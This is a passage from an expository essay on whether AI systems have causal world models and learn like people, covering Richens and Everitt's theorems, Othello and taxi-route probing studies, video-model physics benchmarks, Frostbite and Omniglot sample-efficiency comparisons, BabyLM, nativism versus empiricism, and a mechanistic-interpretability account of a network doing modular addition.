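Their proof recovers the causal model from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a randomly chosen plant will flower, and always bets on the more likely outcome once it knows what has changed. We tell it that the gardener has fertilised every plant, and that frost has then killed the buds on a randomly chosen share $r$ of them. If fertiliser causes flowering, the chance of a flower is $0.8(1-r)$, so the agent will switch to betting against flowers when $r$ passes 0.375. If sunlight is the cause, the chance is $0.5(1-r)$, so the agent will bet against flowers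 as soon as there is any frost. We can therefore tell from its bets which causal model it has, without looking inside it. Richens and Everitt can combine many such changes to recover the whole network of causes that affect the agent's success.

The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe, although it may be told what the change is. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, but the agent's decision must not affect the environment, just as a bet about a plant doesn't affect the plant. This last condition excludes most of what robots and game players do, though a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to decisions that do affect the environment. The theorem also excludes a few finely tuned environments in which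 a cause makes no difference to the expected outcome. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may miss weak causes.

No real system performs well under every possible change, so the theorem does not prove that any existing model has a complete causal picture of the world. The theorem is more useful for predicting failures. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. She will misjudge some patients' risk unless she knows how the treatment, the diseases and the symptoms affect one another. The same would be true of a medical AI, however accurate it had been on the old ward.

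Language models can learn the results of interventions by reading, which weakens an argument against them that the two theorems seem to support. The argument is that robust decisions require a causal model, observation alone can't generally supply one, and a language model only observes text that it had no part in producing. But much of what people write reports what happened when somebody did something. Medical journals publish the results of trials, repair manuals explain what each adjustment does, and people complain online about what went wrong when they changed a setting. In the garden example, one sentence would be enough to answer the question: "I tossed a coin for each plant, and 80% of the ones I fertilised flowered, against 20% of the rest." A model that reads this sentence has the result of an intervention it didn't carry out. Models that train by reinforcement learning, or that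 run code and get the results back, also intervene themselves.

Text therefore makes it possible to learn about causes, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will. Richens and Everitt note that language models score well on tests of causal reasoning, but that researchers disagree about whether they reason causally. A model can repeat that smoking causes cancer because thousands of documents contain that claim. Text also contains many false claims about causes. A better test would give the model the results of a few experiments with invented plants and chemicals, then ask about an action that nobody had tried, so that the model couldn't answer by repeating a reported effect.

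In a related paper, *General agents contain world models*, the same group (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent must have an internal model of the world if it reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals with several steps. The roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 claim that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because the world is its own best model, therefore cannot be true of such agents.

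A simple example shows how the proof works. A robot presses a button that opens a door with some unknown probability. We have the robot choose between two goals for its next 50 presses: the door opens at most $k$ times, or it opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot will choose the more likely goal. If it chooses "more than $k$" until $k$ reaches about 35 and then switches, it is behaving as if the door opens about 70% of the time. With similar questions, we can recover the probability of every outcome of every action in the environment from the robot's choices alone.

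The accuracy of the recovered model depends on two things. One is $n$, the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. The other is $\delta$, the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With $\delta = 0.1$, for example, the agent achieves a goal at least 72% of the time if the best agent would achieve it 80% of the time. If $P$ is the true probability of some outcome and $\hat{P}$ is the recovered one, then

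$$|\hat{P}-P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an outcome with a probability of one half, an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ that handles goals of 50 steps must know that probability to within about 0.11. For goals of 1,000 steps, the error is at most 0.024. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one at goals of 1,000 steps must know the probability to within 0.07. Relative to an event's probability, the bound is much weaker for rare events. With $\delta = 0.1$ and 50 steps, it allows an error of about 0.007 for an outcome whose true probability is 0.001, so a capable agent may know almost nothing about how likely rare dangers are.

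The theorem also has an exception for agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent can always act perfectly without having learned these probabilities. To choose the better of two buttons, for example, it only has to know which is more likely to work.

The proof assumes a finite environment whose rules never change, in which the agent can see everything relevant and can get from any state to any other. Real environments are seldom like that. Richens and colleagues tested whether they could recover a model from an agent's choices in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

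The recovered model may also not be a full causal model. A greenhouse robot could know exactly how temperature and humidity will change after each of its actions without knowing which of them affects the other at a given moment. It could still achieve any goal with its usual controls, and would need to know the direction of the effect only if someone interfered with one of them, such as by bringing in a dehumidifier. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

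They also say that the theorem proves only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. An enormous lookup table that listed the right action for every goal and situation would also meet the theorem's conditions, so it would contain all the information in a world model, but Block would still call it stupid. To find out whether a system represents its world in a usable form, researchers have to test particular networks.

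### World models in trained networks

GPT-6 Astra wrote down its rules for the ARC-AGI-3 games, so anyone could read them. Most networks don't do this, so researchers have to infer what the networks represent. The best-known attempt used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and a new disc turns over any line of opposing discs that it traps. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc, so a player has to know the colours of the discs on the board to know which moves are legal.

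In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from Othello games. The lists didn't describe the board or the rules, but the network learned to predict moves that were almost always legal. The researchers then trained a separate small program, called a probe, which successfully read the state of each square from the network's internal activity. A probe can mislead, because it might compute the board from traces of the moves in that activity. So the researchers also changed the activity to represent a different board, for example by turning a black disc white, and the network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. As Richens and Everitt point out, this worked even for boards outside the training distribution. The network evidently had a representation of the board and used it to predict moves.

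The Othello network shows that training on prediction alone can produce part of a world model, but it doesn't show that this happens whenever a network predicts well. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using New York taxi directions. They trained transformers on lists of turns between a starting point and a destination. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, which is the usual test. But a network can pass that test without tracking its location, because most junctions allow several legal turns and a guess based on the last few turns will usually be one of them.

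Vafa and colleagues therefore compared whole routes. If two routes end at the same junction, the same continuations are possible from both, and if they end at different junctions, some continuation should be possible from only one. A network with an accurate map would follow both rules, but these networks often broke them. The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' outputs and found streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

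The errors mattered when the researchers forced detours at about one turn in a hundred. A network trained on the shortest routes then reached its destination about two thirds of the time, down from almost every time. A network trained on random routes did much better, presumably because its training data included what happens after a wrong turn. Similarly, in Othello, a network trained on random games passed the tests of consistency, while one trained on championship games did not. Expert play covers only a small part of what the rules allow, so a network can predict it without learning all the rules.

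A second study by Vafa and other colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), asked whether a network that predicts the motion of planets has discovered gravity. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be without knowing what force held it in its orbit. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law that also covers falling apples and tides:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

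Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers trained a transformer on the orbits in millions of simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the transformer had already organised its knowledge around Newton's law, but its predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted the predicted forces, they got a nonsensical one, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula.

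Newton's law is valuable because the same formula works for comets, moons and spacecraft. A network that needs a new rule for each group of solar systems has something more like a collection of Kepler's orbits, and its near-perfect predictions did not reveal this. Two fair objections limit what the study shows. The network was not trained on forces while it was learning to predict orbits, so it may have contained the necessary information in a form that a little extra training could not bring out. Botvinick and colleagues might add that a model which predicts orbits perfectly is well suited to its task, whether or not it resembles Newton's.

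Both of Vafa's studies used small networks trained for a single purpose, so they are poor evidence about what the leading models of 2026 know. They are much more useful as evidence about how to test models, because a tester who had looked only at how accurately the networks predicted the next turn or position would have wrongly concluded that they had learned a street map and a law of gravity.

### Intuitive physics in video models

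Researchers can use videos to test machines on something close to what Lake and colleagues had in mind, because a system that predicts what happens next in a video has to deal with solid objects that fall, collide and disappear behind one another. Developmental psychologists show infants an impossible event, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and check whether they look at it longer than at a possible one. Researchers can run a similar test on a video model by measuring how far its predictions are from what actually happens. If the model has learned that objects persist, the error should jump when the toy vanishes.

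In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta reported that V-JEPA, a network trained only to fill in missing parts of ordinary videos, told possible events from impossible ones 98% of the time on an earlier test of this kind. V-JEPA predicts an abstract summary of the missing part, and networks that predicted every pixel instead did little better than chance. V-JEPA had no built-in knowledge of objects, and even a version trained on a single week of video did better than chance. This is good evidence for DeepMind's side of the argument with Lake's group, who had doubted that a fairly generic network could learn such things by gradient descent.

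Harder tests soon showed the limits of this achievement. The same year, Florian Bordes and colleagues released IntPhys 2, which also pairs possible events with impossible ones. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) lists the four principles it covers: objects continue to exist, keep their properties, move without jumping from place to place, and don't pass through one another. In the more complex scenes, most models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, while people were nearly perfect.

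Models that answer questions about videos can also get the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a model may correctly answer that a ball fell off a table just because balls in videos usually do. To prevent this, Benno Krojer and colleagues built a test from pairs of nearly identical videos in which the same question has opposite answers. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Random guessing would get a quarter of the pairs right, and always giving the more likely answer would get none. People got 93% of the pairs right, and the best openly available model of 2025 got 40%.

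*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* points out that a model may score well on such tests because it is sensitive to the physical structure of a scene, or just because it is good at judging how videos usually continue, and that a benchmark score cannot fully separate these explanations.

Systems that generate videos raise the same problem, but their output can look so realistic that the problem is harder to notice. *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024) describes a test similar to the bouncing-ball test that Lake and colleagues had proposed. The researchers trained video generators on simple simulated scenes of moving and colliding shapes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. The generators followed the laws of motion almost perfectly for speeds and sizes within the range of that data, but made large errors outside it. They seemed to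 imitate the most similar training example, and they gave more weight to colour than to shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator given a red square to set in motion turned it into a ball, a change that would surprise an infant.

For a benchmark called Physics-IQ, researchers filmed real events, such as objects falling or liquids pouring. They gave video generators the beginning of each film to continue, then compared the results with what had really happened. The best generator available at the start of 2025 scored less than a third of the maximum. How realistic a generator's videos looked was unrelated to how well it predicted events, and Sora, which made some of the most convincing videos, was among the worst at prediction. Those systems are now old, and their scores should not be applied to current generators. *Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) refines the method, and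 *SciWorldBench* (2026) extends the testing of video models to scientific experiments.

Comparing a generated video with a real one still tests prediction, the lowest of Pearl's levels. As the title of *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) suggests, a video can show something that might easily have happened without showing what a particular cause would produce. *PhysResponse* (2026) therefore tests video generators with controlled interventions. In this kind of test, researchers change one thing about a scene and check whether the right things change in the video. If they replace a rubber ball rolling towards some cardboard boxes with a steel ball of the same size and speed, the boxes should move further. A generator that moved the boxes the same distance in both videos might make each video look natural, and only comparing them would reveal that it had ignored the ball's weight.

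## Comparing how much experience people and machines need

Sample efficiency is how much a learner achieves for a given amount of experience. Lake and colleagues thought people were so much more sample-efficient than the neural networks of 2016 that the two probably learned in different ways. To show the gap, they set the challenges of learning to play the video game Frostbite and learning new handwritten characters.

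### The Frostbite challenge

In Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983, the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. Landing on a floe adds a piece to the igloo only while the floe is white. Fish are worth extra points, but bears, snow geese and the water are deadly. Once the igloo is finished, the player has to get inside before time runs out.

DeepMind's 2015 network trained on about 924 hours of Frostbite and replayed each frame from memory about eight more times. It still scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. Later variants reached 83% and 96% of the gamer's score with the same amount of training. The variant that reached 83% was at 19% after 116 hours and below 3.5% after two hours. Pressing buttons at random would have earned about 1.5%.

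Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, who co-wrote the paper, also tried the game. Both watched two minutes of expert play, and within 20 minutes of practice each had a session that beat the professional's average of 4,335 points. This was an informal test by two people with a stake in the result, but the difference between 20 minutes and 924 hours is too large for that to matter much.

Lake and colleagues cared as much about what people could do with their knowledge. Someone who has learned Frostbite can immediately aim for the lowest possible score, get as close as possible to 300 points without going over, or beat a friend by only a little to spare the friend's feelings. They can also try to die quickly, touch every floe exactly once, finish each level at the last possible moment, or teach somebody else to play. The network had learned which actions led to a high score, so it would have needed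 retraining for nearly all of these goals.

Researchers have since built networks that learn from much less experience. A standard test now limits them to 100,000 steps in each of 26 Atari games, or about two hours of play per game. Under this limit, the network in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023) scored 2,385 points at Frostbite and beat the human score in 12 of the 26 games. Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, averaged the estimates of five such networks. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the human score, this raised the average over the middle half of the results from 0.84 to 0.96. A single network about the same size as the five combined got 0.72, so the extra parameters did not help by themselves.

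| Frostbite player | Hours of play | Share of the professional's score |
|---|---|---|
| Professional gamer | 2 | 100% |
| DeepMind's network, 2015 | 924 | under 10% |
| Improved variant | 2 | under 3.5% |
| The same variant | 924 | 83% |
| *Bigger, Better, Faster* | 2 | 55% |

The gap in practice time has therefore narrowed greatly, although Frostbite remains one of the harder games. There is less sign of progress on flexibility. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, trained agents that scored about 300 points at Frostbite scored about 10 when the researchers moved the floes to an easier layout.

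### Learning a game by working out its rules

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, built a program that learns games in the way Lake and colleagues had recommended. The program, EMPA, looks for a description of the game in terms of objects, what happens when they touch, and how to win or lose. It rates each possible description $\theta$ by Bayes' rule:

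$$p(\theta \mid \text{play so far}) \propto p(\text{play so far} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)$$

Suppose an orange block could be something to push, something to collect or something deadly. EMPA tests these descriptions by walking into the block. If it moves, that single observation rules out the other two descriptions, whose predictions were wrong. EMPA then uses the best description to simulate the game and plan its moves. With ten kinds of object there are more than $10^{37}$ possible descriptions, but each contact can eliminate a large share of them.

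Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games. They measured efficiency by how many levels a player completed and how few steps this took. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games, and better on about two thirds of the 90. A later version of DeepMind's network was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22.

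But EMPA had a large advantage. It received a list of objects and positions instead of pixels, and it described games in the language they were written in. It therefore started with the concepts of pushing, collecting and destroying, and only had to find out which applied. The experiment shows how much time the right concepts save, but not where a learner could get them. In *Language and Experience* (2025), another model that builds theories of a game's dynamics solved all ten new games within ten lives, and the median person solved nine.

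### Language models as players

Language models offer a way to get the concepts without programming them. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models twelve games of the same type and compared the models with 32 people. The models read the positions of coloured objects as text and had to discover what the objects did. Their weights never changed, so everything they learned about a game was in the record of play in their input.

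The models took about as many steps as people to win a level for the first time, but they won fewer levels, from 11% for the weakest model to 65% for the best, compared with 75% for people. They also improved less after a first win. People needed a median of 32 steps to win the same level again, while the models' medians ranged from 45 to 88, mostly because the smaller ones repeated their first winning route, including detours that a person who had understood the level would skip. The instructions gave the models general hints about games of this kind, so they did not have to discover everything.

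The results are worse when models have to rely on sight. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular phone and computer games and had 106 people play ten of them for two minutes each. The best of seven models reached 8.5% of the median human score, even though the game paused every second to give it time to respond. The models did about as badly at puzzles and turn-based games, so slow reactions do not explain the gap. In *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), networks each trained on one Atari game beat all the general models in 14 of 16 games. The general models often misjudged which way an object was moving.

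Both studies used models that are no longer the best, such as GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. GPT-6.2 has since completed the ARC-AGI-3 games in no more actions than the human baseline, so the 8.5% is weak evidence about the leading models of December 2026. The ARC result doesn't show that the figure has risen to 100% either, because the ARC games use simple grids and advance only when the player acts. Lake and colleagues' list of alternative goals would be a good test for the leading models, since researchers can simply instruct them to pursue a goal such as "lose as slowly as possible".

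### The Characters challenge

People can recognise a new letter after seeing it once. They can also draw it in their own handwriting, identify its strokes and invent another letter in the same style. Lake's group built a dataset called Omniglot to test machines on these abilities. It contains 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets, with each character drawn by 20 people. In the recognition task, the learner sees one example and has to find the same character among 20 from the same alphabet.

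The group's own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a procedure for drawing it. From one image, it infers which pen strokes probably produced the character, and it can then vary the strokes to draw new examples. Judges trying to tell its drawings from people's were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reviewed what other researchers had done with the dataset over three years. Many reported error rates of a few per cent, but on easier versions of the task. Some chose the 20 characters from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart, and created extra training characters by rotating existing ones. One popular design, the prototypical network, had an error rate of 4.0% under those conditions and 13.7% on the original task.

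The original task already allowed practice on 30 other alphabets, far more than most people learn, so the review also reported results after practice on only five.

| Recognition errors | 30 practice alphabets | 5 practice alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.2% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 30.1% |

People made errors at most 4.5% of the time. BPL hardly needed the additional alphabets because its designers had built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, while the networks had to learn about characters from the practice set. Networks eventually mastered recognition. One trained on rotated and distorted characters had reached a 1.5% error rate by the time of the review. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) describes a network that beat people on the original task without such altered characters. The network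 had a built-in bias towards comparing parts of the two images. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) introduced a harder dataset because the latest methods were almost perfect on Omniglot.

Recognition was only one of five tasks, though, and Lake's group had asked for a single model that could do all of them. As of 2019, nobody had tried this with a neural network. Researchers had mostly worked on matching images, although the challenge was meant to test whether a model had concepts it could use for many purposes.

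### Words heard and words read

The gap is widest in language. A child hears a few million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by about age 13. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 4.4 trillion words, which is 44,000 times as many as 100 million.

Developers use this much text because it makes models better overall, so the figure does not show how much a network needs to learn grammar. The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests this by limiting entrants to 100 million words of training text, or 10 million in a stricter version. Much of the text is transcribed speech, some of it addressed to children. One of the tests checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "the cats annoy Tim" and "the cats annoys Tim".

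The organisers reported that the winning models of 2023 outscored models trained on trillions of words. Most attempts to imitate childhood by starting with easy text brought little or no benefit. In 2024, no entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' own baselines. These results suggest that a network can learn a good deal of grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but they do not show that it learns as a child does. A 13-year-old can also hold a conversation, follow an argument and tell a lie. The winning models went through their text many times, whereas a child does not hear the same 100 million words repeatedly. The organisers later limited entrants to ten passes.

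Average scores can also hide the mistakes that matter most to linguists. To turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, English speakers move the "is" that belongs to the main clause. A simpler rule, moving the first "is", would give "is the man who tall is happy?", which children almost never say. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks on speech addressed to children. The networks predicted such speech well, but the questions they formed fit the incorrect rule better than the correct one.

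In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head at times between the ages of six and 25 months. The video covered about 1% of his waking life. The network learned to match what the camera showed with what people were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the boy's surroundings, it chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of unfamiliar objects against a plain background, it was right 35% of the time.

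This is good evidence that a learner can connect some nouns with things by noticing what occurs together, without any built-in idea of what words are for. The network had the advantage that people had already transcribed the speech into separate words. But the child could point, reach for the ball and see how his parents reacted, and the network could do none of these things.

### What counts as experience

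All these comparisons depend on when one starts counting experience. For Frostbite, Lake and colleagues counted hours of play, but the professional gamer was an adult who had already seen birds, water and other video games. The network started with random weights and no previous training. A 30-year-old gamer who had been awake for 16 hours a day would have had about 175,000 hours of waking experience.

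| What counts | Person | Network | Who had more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing Frostbite | 2 hours | 924 hours | The network, by a factor of 462 |
| All waking experience | $30 \times 365 \times 16 \approx 175{,}000$ hours | 924 hours | The person, by a factor of 190 |

Neither count is quite fair. The first leaves out everything the gamer already knew, and the second counts every hour of the gamer's life as practice for Frostbite. The totals would be equal if about 0.5% of the gamer's life, or five minutes a day, had been relevant. A person probably spends more time than that learning how objects move and what other creatures want.

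Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much this earlier experience helps in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They redrew a simple game so that ladders, keys and enemies no longer looked familiar, without changing how the game worked. The time people took to finish it rose from about two minutes to more than 20. Much of people's apparent speed in learning a game therefore comes from knowledge they already have. However, people were still far faster than the networks of the time, so knowing what things look like does not fully explain their speed.

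With a language model, the same two ways of counting give the opposite result. If only the new game counts, the models that Botos and colleagues tested discovered how to win about as quickly as people. If all earlier training counts, a language model has received tens of thousands of times as many words as a person. A consistent comparison should either include both the gamer's 30 years and the model's pretraining or leave out both.

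Evolution could not have passed on knowledge in the way that pretraining does, though some people would count it as human experience because it shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. The human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it could store at most about 750 megabytes, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Genes therefore cannot specify each connection, as a file of trained weights does, but they can specify how the brain grows, how it learns and perhaps a few useful expectations. The closest equivalent to evolution in machines is the work of engineers, who have spent decades trying out designs and keeping the ones that learn well. It seems fairest to compare evolution with engineering, upbringing with pretraining, and practice at a new task with what the model does with its prompt. The match is imperfect because a network's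 weights are random before pretraining, whereas a newborn's brain already has some structure.

Whether adapting within a prompt counts as learning depends partly on how the word is defined. The model's weights stay the same, and nothing carries over once the session ends unless it keeps notes. But its behavior changes with experience, which is enough for learning in the ordinary sense. It is more useful to ask how long the improvement lasts and how far it goes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that leading models played an obscure card-based game up to 30 times, taking notes, without improving. Even a guide written by an experienced player helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the game's 21 objectives.

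That changed within months. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other leading models gained two or three. GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than the median score of people who had played under similar conditions. Astra did well partly because of one card that let it bypass much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had found the same trick, but Epoch AI banned the card so that scores would depend on more than a single discovery. Models can therefore now learn from practice without changing their weights, but a score above the median person's partly reflects how well a model plays before it has practised.

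### Nativists and empiricists

The argument about sample efficiency continues a much older one. Nativists hold that people are born with knowledge or concepts about particular subjects, such as objects, numbers or grammar, while empiricists hold that people get such knowledge from experience. The best-known nativist argument, made by the linguist Noam Chomsky, is that children hear too little evidence to explain the grammar they end up with.

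Marcus applied nativism to machines in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). DeepMind had described its Go program AlphaGo Zero as learning without human knowledge. Marcus pointed out that its designers had built in a method for searching through possible moves, as well as convolution, which suits the layout of a board. He proposed that general AI would need a richer starting point, including representations of objects, places and causes, operations over variables, and a way of weighing costs against benefits. For a nativist, EMPA and BPL are good evidence for this proposal, because both started with concepts of their subject and learned about as efficiently as people.

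The philosopher Cameron Buckner defends a moderate empiricism in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023). He argues that critics of deep learning attack a blank-slate view that the great empiricists never held. John Locke and David Hume thought that the mind starts with general faculties, such as perception, memory, imagination and attention, which it uses to extract ideas from experience. Buckner thinks engineers should build such faculties into machines. In his view, empiricists can accept convolution, because it helps with pictures of any subject, but not built-in knowledge that solid objects persist or that sentences have clauses.

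Both sides accept that a learner needs some inductive bias, so evidence that networks need one does not decide between them. They disagree about whether that bias has to be about particular subjects. Lake and colleagues took no firm position on this, and Tsividis and colleagues attribute the knowledge people bring to a game to evolution, development and culture together.

Language models have weakened one nativist argument. They learn new games quickly although nobody programmed them with the concepts of pushing or collecting, so a machine can acquire such concepts from data. Engineers therefore don't have to supply everything on Marcus's list by hand. The models are much weaker evidence about children, who learn from a tiny fraction as many words. A nativist can reasonably say that the models' trillions of words make up for something a child has at birth and they lack.

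Studies with child-sized data are more relevant to that claim, and so far they don't clearly favour either side. The BabyLM results and the head-camera network show that general-purpose learning achieves more with a child's data than many nativists would have expected. The networks' mistakes with questions suggest that children have some bias that standard networks lack, but this may be a general preference for nested structure rather than knowledge of grammar, and Buckner could accept such a preference. Training the same network with and without that preference, on everything one child sees and hears, would be a much better test than comparing a child with a model trained on text from the internet.

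## Finding out which algorithm a model has learned, and whether it resembles ours

Two learners can start with different biases, receive different amounts of data and still solve a problem in the same way. They can also get the same scores while solving it quite differently. Zednik's criterion, Algorithmic Similarity, concerns how the problem is solved, so applying it means overcoming the Black Box Problem and finding out which rules and representations a trained network uses.

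### What a look inside could show

In *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence 2017*, Zednik considers three possible outcomes of the search for a model's algorithm: researchers may fail to work it out, find that it is unlike ours, or find that it is like ours. He holds that finding similarity would be evidence of intelligence, but that the other two outcomes would not be evidence for or against it.

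He seems right about failure, as long as human-like algorithms are no easier to recognise than others. He is not quite right about a difference. Let $I$ mean that the machine is intelligent and $S$ that its algorithms resemble ours. Zednik treats similarity as sufficient for intelligence, so $P(I \mid S) = 1$ and

$$P(I) = P(S) + \big(1 - P(S)\big)\,P(I \mid \text{not } S)$$

Suppose someone gives the machine a 50% chance of being intelligent and a 20% chance of having algorithms like ours. If she learns that its algorithms are different, the equation lowers her estimate for intelligence to 37.5%, because part of the 50% came from the possibility of similarity. The drop is modest because she already thought similarity was unlikely. But Zednik also argues that similarity is likely. Someone he has persuaded might put similarity at 80% and intelligence at 90%, and the same discovery would lower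 her estimate for intelligence to 50%.

What researchers find in place of a human-like algorithm matters even more. If they found that a fluent chatbot used stored replies, like Block's lookup-table machine, that would be strong evidence against its intelligence. An unfamiliar method that solved every problem of a given kind would be much weaker evidence against it, and might even count in the machine's favour. Algorithmic Similarity puts both in the same class, since neither resembles what people do.

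### Nurture and situatedness

Zednik expects models to learn algorithms similar to ours. He concedes that learning procedures such as backpropagation are biologically implausible, so the "nature" of a learned system is unlike ours. But its "nurture" is increasingly similar, because it learns from the articles, books, pictures and videos that people make for one another. If the data shape the final algorithm more than the learning procedure does, the algorithm should come to resemble ours.

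His other reason is situatedness, meaning that machines increasingly act in the same surroundings as people. A self-driving car has to use roads built for human drivers, so it may learn to use road signs much as people do. In *You Are What You Eat*, the philosopher Andy Clark (2015) had already questioned the common idea that machines that learn from big data will be alien intelligences.

Both arguments are about what to expect before anyone looks inside a network. Researchers have since looked inside quite a few, and addition is the task they understand best.

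### How researchers read out an algorithm

In his later work on the Black Box Problem, Zednik stresses that a system is opaque to a particular person, who lacks the knowledge needed to explain what it does. A bank clerk who uses a loan-assessment program needs to know what its inputs and outputs mean. An engineer who wants to correct the program needs to know which internal variables connect its inputs to its outputs. Comparing a network with a brain requires the engineer's kind of knowledge, and a list of weights doesn't provide it, because the important representations are often spread over many weights.

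Mechanistic interpretability is research that works out, by inspection and intervention, the computations inside a trained network. A typical study goes as follows:

1. Find a candidate representation, such as a pattern of activity that rises and falls with some property of the input.
2. Intervene on it by strengthening, removing or replacing the pattern while the network runs.
3. Check whether the output changes in the way the proposed algorithm predicts.

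A researcher studying the network that supposedly confused tanks with weather might find units that respond to bright skies. The network could register brightness without using it, so this finding alone wouldn't show that its answers depend on the weather. If raising those units' activity changed its answer from "enemy" to "friendly" while the tank stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the network relies on the weather. The Othello researchers used this kind of test when they changed the colour of a disc in their network's internal board.

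*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) compares such work with explanation in biology, where scientists divide a system into parts, find out what each part does and show how the parts together produce the behaviour. An optional last step is to rebuild the mechanism from the explanation. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, worked out how a group of units in an image network detected curves, then implemented the same algorithm from scratch in a new network.

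### A network that adds by turning circles

The clearest case is a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round at a fixed value, as hours do on a clock. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that added numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping round at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and nothing to show that 7 comes after 6. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

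The model soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen, so it had memorised answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

An ordinary clock shows the idea behind the method the network had found. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so 8 is 240 degrees and 6 is 180. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60, and 60 degrees is 2 o'clock. The network does the same on a circle with 113 positions, except that it works with sines and cosines instead of angles. Let $a$ and $b$ be the inputs and $c$ a possible answer, and write their positions on the circle as the angles

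$$\alpha = \frac{2\pi k a}{113},\qquad \beta = \frac{2\pi k b}{113},\qquad \gamma = \frac{2\pi k c}{113}$$

where $k$ says how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind round the circle. The network represents each input by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines the two turns by the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

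Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score based on

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. On a single circle some wrong answers also score close to 1, so the network uses five circles, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. The table shows the scores for an answer that is wrong by 8, assuming all five circles count equally.

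| Value of $k$ | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| Answer off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The two answers are almost at the same point on the circle with $k = 14$, but almost opposite each other on the circle with $k = 35$.

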